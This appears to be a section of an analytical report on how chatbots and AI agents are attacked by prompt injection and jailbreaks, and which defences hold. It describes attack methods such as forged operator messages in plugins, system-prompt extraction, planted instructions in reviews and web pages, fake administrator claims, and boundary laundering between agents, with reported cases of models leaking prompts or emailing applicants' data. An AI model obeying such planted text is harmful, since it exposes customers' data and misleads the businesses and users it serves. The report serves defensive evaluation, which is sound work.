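People and the search program both attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. In each combination, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per combination. However, this compares a crowd with a single run of one program. Only three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

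Most human attempts failed. Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, but some did, and one working attack is enough if its author shares it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 29% without it. The competition tried Spotlighting on only one task, so this result does not show that Spotlighting generally makes models more vulnerable.

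### Guardrails and unfamiliar prompts

A defence can also fail against new attacks that are not tailored to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts disguised a harmful request as business or research.

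Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

Part of the drop for some models comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guardrail that lets nearly everything through will score much better on the public set. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B dropped by 26.2 points, but Young's totals imply that it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard still declined when only harmful prompts are counted, catching about 90% of those in the public set and about 30% of those in the new one. Granite-Guardian caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set.

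Qwen3Guard's decline could come from contamination, meaning that its training data included the public prompts. The model could also have overfitted without ever seeing those prompts, by learning the typical wording of published attacks instead of what makes a request harmful. A tester could tell the two apart by writing new prompts in the old style. A contaminated model should do worse on them, while a model that had overfitted to the style should still catch them.

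Young did not run that test and accepts that the results cannot prove contamination. The new prompts may just have been harder. One asks which security measures protect against social engineering, which an honest employee might well ask. With only 145 new prompts, each score on them also has a margin of error of about eight points. Whatever the cause, a company choosing a guardrail can write its own harmful and innocent prompts and compare the results with the vendor's published score.

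### What an attack costs

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. Real attackers have to weigh the effort against what they might gain, and few would use that much computing power to get a £10 discount.

When the search succeeded against Spotlighting, it typically needed 14 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 74 on GPT-5 Mini, few enough for a patient customer to send. However, the search received detailed feedback after every attempt, while a customer usually sees only the chatbot's reply.

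Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure this effort directly in *Risk Under Pressure*. They borrow the work factor from computer security, where engineers rate a lock or cipher by how much work it takes to break. They count the arithmetic operations that the models perform during an attack. Running a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* operations, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 trillion operations for 250 tokens.

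For each limit on the number of steps, λ, the researchers calculate two quantities:

- risk(λ) = the share of attacks that succeed within λ steps
- compute(λ) = the average number of operations spent per attack, which stops at the first success

A risk-compute curve plots risk against the compute an attacker uses. A steep rise at the left means the model takes little compute to break, while a curve that stays low means that even an attacker with a lot of compute achieves little. The researchers also report the compute at which half of the attacks have succeeded. For Qwen2.5 7B, the results were as follows.

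| Type of jailbreak | Operations until half succeed | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 399.7 trillion | 73% |
| Rewriting by another model | 38.9 trillion | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 22.8 trillion | 94% |

Templates and rewriting have similar success rates, but rewriting costs 70% more. The gradient attack costs over 17 times as much as templates and works less often, so an attacker who cares about cost has no reason to use it here. A larger model also offers less protection than the gradient results suggest. From the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion-parameter version, the cost of the gradient attack grew 20-fold, while the cost of templates grew only 2.8-fold.

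Even the compute-heavy gradient attacks took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 harmful requests, or one to three minutes per request. But Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and did not adapt their attacks to particular defences. They also left out factors that matter when attacking a live product, such as the attacker's own time and the loss of accounts that the operator closes.

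### Attacks copied from one model to another

An attacker can avoid some of this effort by reusing an attack developed on another model, but whether it succeeds depends on the kind of attack and how similar the models are.

Hofer and colleagues took gradient attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The attacks succeeded in 22–36% of attempts on larger Qwen models, at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ehghaghi and colleagues copied attacks from a small open model to Qwen3-8B and succeeded in 15% of cases. After the first few steps, more computation on the small model did not make the attacks that worked there any better at breaking Qwen3-8B. Their paper gives two different names for the small model, so it is unclear how closely it was related to Qwen3-8B.

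Attacks in ordinary language may transfer more easily. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used copies of shopping, travel and other websites with deceptive pop-ups. Pages refined against one agent also worked on two others in 84–95% of runs. However, all three agents used fairly small open models, and the original pop-ups had already worked on the first agent about 90% of the time when it had no defence. The high transfer rate may therefore be due more to how readily such agents click on pop-ups than to the refinements.

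A copy of the product can be more useful to an attacker than a copy of the model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, tested many messages in a simulation of an office vending machine before manipulating the real one. The message that worked falsely identified the sender as a trusted administrator. An attacker could similarly practise on one shop's chatbot and then use what worked on another shop that bought the same product, so each shop would see only part of the activity.

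### When cost protects a marketing system

Suppose an attack costs *D* to develop and *c* each time someone uses it. If it succeeds with probability *q* and each success is worth *g*, then *n* uses earn

*n*(*qg* − *c*) − *D*

For example, if an attack gets a £20 refund from a chatbot 30% of the time and each attempt costs £1, it earns an average of £5 per attempt. If it cost £200 to develop, it loses money when used once but breaks even after 40 attempts. The shop could stop an attacker from breaking even by allowing only one refund per verified customer, even if the chatbot remained just as easy to fool.

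Making an attack take many attempts protects well against casual pranks. A visitor who wants a funny screenshot will probably leave after a few refusals, so the shop may only need to make success rare within the first ten messages. This works less well against an attacker who enjoys the challenge. Katherine Long sent the Wall Street Journal's vending machine more than 140 messages, though she could gain only free snacks and a story.

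The cost of developing an attack also gives little protection against planted text. Once a seller has paid to develop a deceptive kettle listing, it can target every shopping assistant that reads it at almost no extra cost, so even a low success rate can be profitable. Hofer and colleagues found that developing a reusable attack took about 2.4 hours, compared with 0.6 hours for an attack on one task. On Qwen3-4B, the reusable attacks worked almost as well on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones. On GPT-5, they succeeded in 4.7% of attempts overall and never on the travel tasks, which the researchers had kept out of development.

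Attackers can reuse strategies that worked, as well as the text of an attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash by teams of AI agents. With a fixed set of strategies, the agents succeeded in 66% of scenarios within 150 queries. They succeeded in 95% when they started with no strategies but could record each one that worked for use in later scenarios. A marketplace that measures each attack separately would underestimate an attacker who learns from earlier attacks in this way.

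### Defences that faced adaptive attacks in 2026

Nasr and colleagues concluded that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little lasting protection. They thought a more promising approach was to generate new attacks throughout training, which had worked for image classifiers. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

In a test modelled on Gray Swan's 2025 competition, GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. None of the human attacks from that competition worked on GPT-5.6, although they had succeeded on earlier models. But GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, so a different attacker might do better. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on especially strong attacks and kinds of task they had kept out of its training, it resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks.

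In a harder test that Google DeepMind published in November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues gave 16 agents a shared budget of 320 queries per scenario and let them exchange notes and see one another's best attempts. The agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the agents succeeded.

| Model under attack | Within 150 queries | Within 320 queries |
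|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Attacks reused from Gray Swan's competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. Weaker Gemini models also almost never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries, so a company that tested with one of them could have reported an attack success rate close to zero. As an attacker, Argon was better than the weaker models at making the malicious task look necessary for the user's task, the method that had defeated the Prompt Sandwiching defense a year earlier.

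These rates probably overstate the danger to a finished product. The attackers mostly tried to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading, and a model might be more resistant to harmful ones. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. In a smaller test with those defences on, a weaker attacker with 25 queries succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 cases.

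Defences for web agents did much worse. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in screenshots. The original pop-ups got past it in 15.9% of runs on an agent that reads both screenshots and page code. After at most ten rounds of changes, the rate rose to 80.6%. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms on the original pages came from a check that flags pages with too little visual detail, and the attacker could change the background.

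The researchers then retrained another detector, WARD, on their own attack pages. It blocked all of the original pop-ups, but it also flagged 39–77% of harmless pop-ups, depending on the agent. A shopping agent that stopped at so many ordinary notices would be little use. The researchers did not let the attacker adapt to the retrained detector, so its perfect score applies only to fixed attacks.

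Some developers now run adaptive tests on their own defences. *MINE* (2026) introduces a method that removes suspicious passages from documents, and tests it against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. Models using this method answered questions more accurately than those using any other defence tested. Against one of those other defences, a form of Prompt Sandwiching, the attack success rate rose from 16% to 40% when the documents were longer. However, MINE's own developers designed the adaptive attack and used only one design, so outsiders may think of others.

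Extra reasoning before the answer may also help models resist adaptive attacks. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) tested Kimi K2 with a program that adapts its jailbreaks over several turns. The program succeeded on 97% of harmful requests, but on only 42% when the model used its extended reasoning mode. The two judging models agreed on only 79% of a sample of conversations, so the exact figures are uncertain.

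Checks in ordinary software have produced some of the best results. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A program that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a program can recognise an unreleased discount code more easily than a false promise, which a chatbot could phrase in many ways.

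There is far less evidence for software that controls an agent's actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) described it as still unknown whether such controls would withstand a strong adaptive attack. It proposed a test in which attackers would know the software's rules and could also try to trick the person who approves the agent's actions.

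## How the surrounding product weakens or protects a tested model

A developer tests a model, but customers use a product that another company built around it. That company decides which text reaches the model, how to label that text, and what the product does with the reply. These decisions can undo the model's training against attacks, or stop an attack that the model fails to resist.

### Plugins on more than 10,000 websites

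Most small businesses install this software as a ready-made plugin, which adds a chat window to a website and forwards messages to a commercial model. Kaya and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined 17 plugins in a study published in November 2025. They found the plugins' code on 10,417 websites in an August 2024 archive of the web, and on 17,474 in the April 2025 archive. These totals include broken chatbots. Of 200 sites the researchers visited, 125 had a working chatbot.

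A model keeps nothing between messages, so the software has to send it the whole conversation each time. Eight plugins, on about 8,000 of the websites, took the conversation from the visitor's browser and never checked whether the visitor had edited it. A visitor could edit it to make the chatbot appear to have agreed to something. With seven of the eight, the visitor could also add a message labelled as the operator's. The instruction hierarchy gives such messages more weight than a user's, so a forged label helps an attacker even without clever wording. Forging messages made attacks three to eight times as successful.

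The researchers tried to extract the system prompts of 300 live chatbots that all used the same plugin. Asking directly worked on 1%, a forged operator message on 56%, and a forged chatbot message on 55%. In total, 219 chatbots (73%) leaked their prompts. The researchers did not have the real prompts for comparison, so they counted a reply as a leak if at least three of its sentences read like instructions to a chatbot.

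A plugin's developer can fix this by storing the conversation on a server, or by digitally signing each genuine message so that the server can detect changes. Customers would not notice either fix.

### Why stricter instructions did not protect tools

Kaya and colleagues also built an imitation of a water bottle shop's chatbot and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used three system prompts based on common ones from live sites. The plain prompt described a sales agent. A stricter one included an instruction to refuse work outside that role, and the strictest also specifically banned programming.

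One attack asked for computer code. Another targeted a tool that posted a notice in a staff Slack channel whenever a customer mentioned certain topics. The attacker tried to make the chatbot post a web address they had chosen in a company-wide channel, which could start a phishing attack. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the 11 models.

| Attack | Plain prompt | Stricter prompt | Strictest prompt |
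|---|---|---|---|
| Code, requested in a user's message | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Code, requested through a forged chatbot message | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| Tool misuse, requested in a user's message | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Tool misuse, requested through a forged chatbot message | 48% | 67% | 71% |

The researchers could test forged operator messages only on OpenAI's five models. On those models, requests for code succeeded in 98% of attempts with the plain prompt and 24% with the strictest prompt.

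Stricter prompts were effective against the coding request because they specified which jobs the model should refuse, and programming is not a sales agent's job. A rule against unrelated work does not cover posting notices, because that is part of the chatbot's job. The attacker changed only the notice's channel and content, and presented the change as an update to the tool's instructions.

The averages combine very different results for each supplier. When the attacker typed the request as an ordinary user, tool misuse succeeded in all 90 attempts on Google's models, 32 of 90 on Anthropic's and 2 of 150 on OpenAI's. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones may do better, but a better model does not fix a plugin that accepts forged messages.

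Kaya and colleagues had a model rewrite the tool's instructions to include explicit rules, such as using only the channel the shop had chosen. This reduced attack success by 40–75%. A firmer solution would be for ordinary software to set the channel and accept only topics from a fixed list. The chatbot then could not post the attacker's address, whatever it had read. The shop would lose nothing, because it wants the channel to stay the same.

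### Customer reviews in the shop's own knowledge

Fifteen of the plugins could copy a website's pages into the chatbot's library. They copied all the visible text, so they did not separate the shop's product descriptions from customers' reviews.

To estimate how many shops were affected, the researchers randomly chose 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews on their product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots at those 36 shops questions such as why a named customer had complained about a product, and 13 answered with details from the reviews. So 13 of the 100 shops were already open to planted reviews, though nobody showed that an attacker had taken advantage of this. The true share may be higher, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

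In the imitation shop, a planted review contained instructions for the chatbot to search for a rival brand and show the results to anyone who asked about the bottle. With the plain prompt, the attack succeeded in about 40% of attempts when the software added the page to the system prompt, but in 13% when it labelled the page as a tool's output. Seven plugins gave copied pages the same authority as the operator's instructions.

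The researchers also wrote a program that finds the reviews on a page so that a shop can leave them out of what its chatbot reads. It made one mistake on ten shops and cost about five cents a page. Without reviews, though, the chatbot is less useful because it can't tell a shopper that many buyers found a boot too narrow. A shop that wants such answers can keep the reviews and label them as tool output, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

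Kaya and colleagues reported the forged conversations to all eight plugin developers in October 2024. By December, the most popular plugin had moved conversations to its server. The second most popular now logs a warning but still accepts forged messages, because some of its features depend on editing messages. Neither plugin's developer had acted on the problem with reviews when the study came out.

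### Fine-tuning after the safety test

A brand may fine-tune a model on its own copy to get the right tone, but even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) trained five small open models on ordinary tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. The average attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, rose from 32.2% to 39.9%.

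*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found a less consistent effect. In its two 8-billion-parameter models, harmful answers generally became more common early in training, then returned to about their original level. Models trained to answer with a single letter or word sometimes answered harmful questions the same way, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

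The SafeGene experiments used short-answer tasks and an automated judge, so the same error may have inflated their results. With a different judge on one model, successful attacks still rose from 56 to 80 in 2,400 trials. This suggests that safety did decline, but by how much is uncertain.

How a company fine-tunes a model can matter more than whether it does. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares two medical versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The original model scored 1.6 for unsafe answers, while the medical versions scored 61.2 and 4.8.

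Results also vary by chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the same training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. A brand that retrains its model every season therefore needs to test each new version, even if the training data has barely changed.

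These studies measured how models answer harmful requests, which matters to a company worried about publishing an offensive advert. They did not measure whether fine-tuning makes a chatbot more willing to give away discounts.

### Documents that change a model's refusals

Retrieval can weaken refusals without changing the model. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.4% of the questions accurately by itself, and 41.3% when one of the articles contained the answer. All five models showed a large increase. Similarly, a safety sheet on stove fuel in an outdoor retailer's library could give a chatbot dangerous details that it would not have supplied from memory.

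Researchers disagree about the effect of harmless documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that retrieval raised the older Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 9.2%, and that 82% of those answers followed articles with nothing harmful in them. In the newer study, articles on the same topic that lacked the answer lowered three models' rates of harmful answers or barely changed them, but raised the rates for the other two, Qwen and Phi. A company can't infer the effect on its own chatbot from either study, because the effect depends on the model.

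Retrieval can also make an attack fail. An and colleagues found that jailbreaks that had worked on models without retrieval no longer worked once the software added documents. Testing the model alone can therefore overstate the danger to a product as well as understate it.

### Other languages, long conversations and replaced models

The websites in the plugin study used 93 languages, and 19% of the sites used a language outside the five most common. Kaya and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models comply with malicious requests more often in languages with little training data. They did not measure this on live chatbots, but a shop that serves customers in Bosnian has good reason to test its chatbot in Bosnian too.

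Long conversations pose a different problem, because a persistent customer can build up concessions over many messages. A test that starts afresh after every message would miss such gradual attacks, like the one on the Wall Street Journal's vending machine. Length alone may do little harm, since adding unrelated Wikipedia articles made all five models in RAG-Safety-Bench less likely to answer harmful questions accurately.

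A company may also switch to a cheaper model, which could reduce the risk from one attack and raise the risk from another. In the plugin study, attempts to misuse the tool through a user's message succeeded in all 30 runs on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 3.5 and in none on the larger Sonnet 4. But when the software added a page with planted reviews to the system prompt, the attack never worked on Haiku and succeeded in 25 of 30 runs on Sonnet. The study suggests that larger models follow instructions in the system prompt more faithfully, including planted ones.

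Sometimes the supplier replaces the model without any action by the shop. An update can make the model less robust. OpenAI, for example, found that GPT-6.2 resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6. Where a supplier offers a fixed version, a shop can stay on it until it has tested the next one, although this delays any improvements. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, and Kaya and colleagues found two chatbots that had stopped working for that reason.

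### Google's layers

The product can also add protection that a test of the bare model leaves out. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five measures that surround Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs:

1. Classifiers, models trained to recognise attacks, examine emails and files and remove those with malicious instructions.
2. Reminders placed around the remaining text tell Gemini to do the user's task and ignore other instructions.
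3. Software refuses to load images from outside addresses and removes suspicious links from the answer.
4. Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
5. When a defence has blocked something, the user sees a notice with a link to an explanation.

Classifiers and reminders depend on a model responding correctly to the attack, and adaptive attackers have beaten several defences of both kinds. Removing links and asking for confirmation can still work after Gemini has followed a planted instruction. Salesforce's fix for ForcedLeak can likewise work after Salesforce's agent has followed one.

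Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains how Google updates these layers. Google keeps its rules about links, confirmations and which tools may follow one another in a central policy engine, where it can change them quickly, for instance to block a pattern of text from a new attack. Updating the classifiers takes longer because Google first generates variants of the attack, then retrains on some and keeps others for testing. It then simulates attacks on its products with and without the changed defence to measure its effect.

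Google has not published those measurements in either account, or the number of legitimate documents its classifiers remove. The closest public figure comes from a small test by Kurakin and colleagues, in which 6 attacks succeeded in 80 cases.

These layers also have drawbacks. An input filter delays every message because it must finish before the model can safely begin. With an output filter, the shop may have to hold back the whole reply until the check is complete, instead of showing it word by word. Link removal can delete a useful link to a manufacturer's size guide unless the shop keeps a list of trusted sites.

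### Why a 99% filter produces mostly false alarms

A filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages sounds accurate. But attacks may be rare. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a million messages contain 100 attacks and 999,900 honest messages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 |
| Honest messages | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter raises 10,098 alarms, and only 99 of them, or about 1%, are real. In general, if *b* is the share of messages that are attacks, *s* the share of attacks that the filter catches and *f* the share of honest messages that it flags, then

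share of alarms that are real = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When attacks are this rare, catching the last 1% of them would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Reducing false alarms would raise that share far more. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could flag only about one legitimate message in 10,000.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the shop handles them. If an employee spends two minutes on each alarm, a million messages create about 337 hours of work. If the software blocks each flagged message instead, it turns away up to 9,999 customers. If 3% of them were about to place a £60 order and gave up, the shop would lose about £18,000 in sales. Blocking the 99 attacks would have to save an average of £182 per attack to make up for that, and most pranks would cost a shop far less.

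The same filter is much more useful where attacks are more common. Suppose all 100 attackers want a refund, and the million messages include 10,000 refund requests. If the shop runs the filter only on those requests, it gets 99 real alarms and 99 false ones. Employees can review these 198 cases in under seven hours, and the filter doesn't delay customers with other questions, such as those about boot sizes.

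A second filter could check whatever the first one flags. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But the filters would probably share some mistakes. A customer who writes "ignore my last message" may set off both, and an attacker can look for wording that gets past either one.

After an alarm, the shop could also let the conversation continue but turn off the discount tool until an employee has reviewed the exchange. An honest customer would still get an answer about delivery times. An attacker who manipulated the model would not get a discount, though they could still share a screenshot of an embarrassing reply.

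### Narrow permissions and human approval

A permission limit, such as a 10% cap on discount codes, works even when no filter detects the attack, but it makes the chatbot less useful. A loyal customer with a damaged tent may deserve more than 10%, but has to wait for an employee and may buy elsewhere. The shop also has to set limits for every tool and update them when its policies change. About two months after one plugin introduced tools, Kaya and colleagues found 144 chatbots with them switched on, 42 of which used tools that the website's own developers had added. Many small companies were therefore making these decisions with little experience.

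The software can require a person to approve each payment or public post. Approval works best when the person sees the details that an attacker would change. A shopper who sees only "Buy headphones for £45?" cannot detect a false delivery address, so the screen also has to show the address and the exact product.

Approval also takes time. If a hotel chain's agent drafts 500 public replies a day and an employee needs one minute to check each, checking them all takes more than eight hours. A complaint posted at night may go unanswered until morning. An agent that waits for a shopper to approve a purchase may miss a bargain that sells out within minutes. People who approve hundreds of harmless actions may also stop reading them, and approval would then still cause delays while providing little protection.

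A company can reduce these drawbacks by asking for approval only when an action is expensive or hard to undo. The agent could order another bag of coffee from the usual shop without asking, but need approval for a new seller, a new address or anything over £50. An attacker could still make small purchases from familiar sellers, so the limit should apply to the day's total as well as to each order.

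### Rate limits and logs

A rate limit caps the number of messages or actions allowed per visitor in a given time. It slows repeated sampling and limits how much free programming work anyone can extract. The server has to enforce the cap, because a visitor can alter a count kept in the browser.

Strict message limits annoy the customers who need the most help. Someone with three missing parcels may send 40 messages in an hour, and colleagues in one office may share an internet address and use up each other's allowance. Limits also do little against a planted review, because the attacker posts it only once and honest shoppers then trigger it with their own questions.

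An attacker could also exploit a limit on total spending by deliberately using up a shop's budget, which would leave its customers without a chatbot. Of the 37 visible chatbots that failed to work in Kaya and colleagues' check, 13 had used up their allowance with OpenAI, though the researchers do not blame attackers for this. Separate allowances for each visitor make such an attack harder.

Logs help show what needs fixing after an attack, though they do not stop one. None of the eight plugins that accepted forged conversations showed the forged messages in its administration panel. Most of the plugins that could copy reviews did not show which text the chatbot had retrieved. An owner reading the log might see an ordinary question followed by an advert for a rival, and be unable to tell which review had caused it.

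A useful log records everything the model received, the source of each passage, and every tool call with its values. Logs also contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, so a company has to protect them, limit who can read them and delete them on schedule. Someone also has to review the logs, or the company may not learn of an attack until a screenshot of it appears online.

### CaMeL: separating decisions from untrusted text

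A design called CaMeL lets an agent use hostile text without letting that text determine the agent's actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a version of Simon Willison's proposal to use one model to make decisions and another to read untrusted material.

A marketing manager might ask an assistant to summarise the week's tent reviews and email the summary to a colleague, Priya. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

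1. A planning model reads the manager's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no reviews. It writes a short program that fetches the reviews, has them summarised and emails the summary to Priya.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the reviews where the planning model cannot see them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the reviews and writes the summary.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the values came from and whether the company's rules permit that use. One rule might forbid sending customers' details outside the company.
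5. The software sends the email.

If a planted review contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the second model may obey, but it can only write text. The program has no step that fetches the customer list, and the review cannot add one.

The review can still affect the summary. It could falsely claim that a rival's tent is safer, and Priya would read that claim in an email from her own company's assistant. CaMeL therefore protects actions better than it protects recommendations, which many dishonest sellers want to influence.

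Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams in which one agent delegates work to others, using 949 attacked tasks per model. When every agent used the CaMeL defense, the average attack success rate across five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect weak attacks, since stronger attacks that adapt to their target have broken every leading model in large tests.

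On 112 professional tasks without attacks, CaMeL lowered the agents' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any data, so it cannot adjust when a page or a database returns something unexpected. To get reasonable results, the researchers had to add a description of every tool's output, and a company would have to do the same for its own tools.

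The few successful attacks exposed a weakness in teams of agents. Each agent treats a message from the agent that called it as a user's request. If the calling agent pastes untrusted text into that message, the receiving agent's planning model treats the text as a trusted instruction. In a demonstration, a planted database entry made a team of agents email job applicants' details to an outsider, even though every agent used CaMeL.

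The researchers call this "boundary laundering". Their improved version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values separately, and the software rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but it reduced the share of completed tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. A company that connects a review-reading agent to an email agent would need this kind of separation between them, even if it had protected each one well.

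Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because they normally look at each page before deciding what to do next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planning model writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for foreseeable situations. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

An attacker can still influence which branch of its plan the agent takes. The plan might be to buy a particular kettle, or the best-reviewed alternative if that kettle is sold out. A seller who plants a false "sold out" notice could win the sale without adding a step to the plan. To prevent that, the software would have to check the shop's stock records instead of relying on the page.

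## How often live systems are attacked and how often attacks succeed

The number of attacks a product receives helps determine whether a filter or an approval step is worth adding, but companies seldom publish that number. Attacks on the public web are easier to study because anyone can download pages and search them for planted instructions.

### Planted instructions on 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as demands to disregard earlier instructions, and reviewed the matches by hand. More than half were harmless, for example tutorials about prompt injection. That left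 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, which belonged to 285 hosts, or about one in 87,000.

Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 cases. The researchers searched them only for servers matching their phrases, so the extra cases help describe injections but not estimate how common they are.

The researchers sorted the injected text into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common template, with 3,504 cases, is an instruction for the model to return random numbers. The table shows the purposes of the injections. Some had several purposes, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

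| Purpose | Injections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt a model's work | 8,894 | Make a program that copies web pages produce nonsense |
| Protect data | 4,093 | Forbid models to reuse a person's profile |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | Make an AI that fills in a form include a telltale word |
| Replace the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | Redirect the model to something unrelated |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | Promote a product or demand a positive review |
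| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Only about a tenth of the injections, 1,521 in all, concerned reputation, the purpose closest to marketing. Of these, 1,040 were meant to promote content or products, 542 to make models cite a certain source, and 502 to get positive reviews, again with some overlap. These counts exaggerate the number of people involved, because the injections came from just 139 hosts, and 540 pages of one website carried the same claim that it was the authoritative source.

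Website operators wrote 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that others supplied, such as job adverts and marketplace listings. User comments and similar posts, which are most like StakeBench's planted reviews, contained only 220 injections on 127 pages. However, shopping sites had higher injection rates than most other kinds of site, even among some of the web's most popular addresses.

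Many injections had been online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues found older copies of most of the affected pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection. The survey therefore measures how much planted text was on the web at one time, not how many new attacks begin each month.

### How often models obeyed the planted text

The researchers next tested whether the injections worked. They picked 100 different injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms, making 5,200 trials, and people checked every answer.

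| What the model received | Model obeyed the injection | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text without the page's code | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's code (HTML) | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's full response, including its headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The small models obeyed most often when they received plain text, at a rate of 8%. The other groups obeyed 2.4–3.4% of the time on the same text. The two closed models obeyed in only 5 of their 800 trials across all four forms.

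Khodayari and colleagues think plain text is riskier because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. In the page's code, a model can detect that a sentence is in a comment or is invisible to readers. Once software has stripped the code, the same sentence looks like part of the article. A company that strips pages to use fewer tokens may therefore make its assistant easier to manipulate.

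Some of the low rates are misleading because trials failed when long pages of code exceeded the smaller models' input limits. Leaving out these failed trials raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. The snapshots caused few failures and had an equally low rate, which also suggests that structure helps.

The plain-text rate could also be too low because the model may never have received the injection in some trials. About half of all the injections in the study were in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page but not as part of its text, and the sample may have included some of these.

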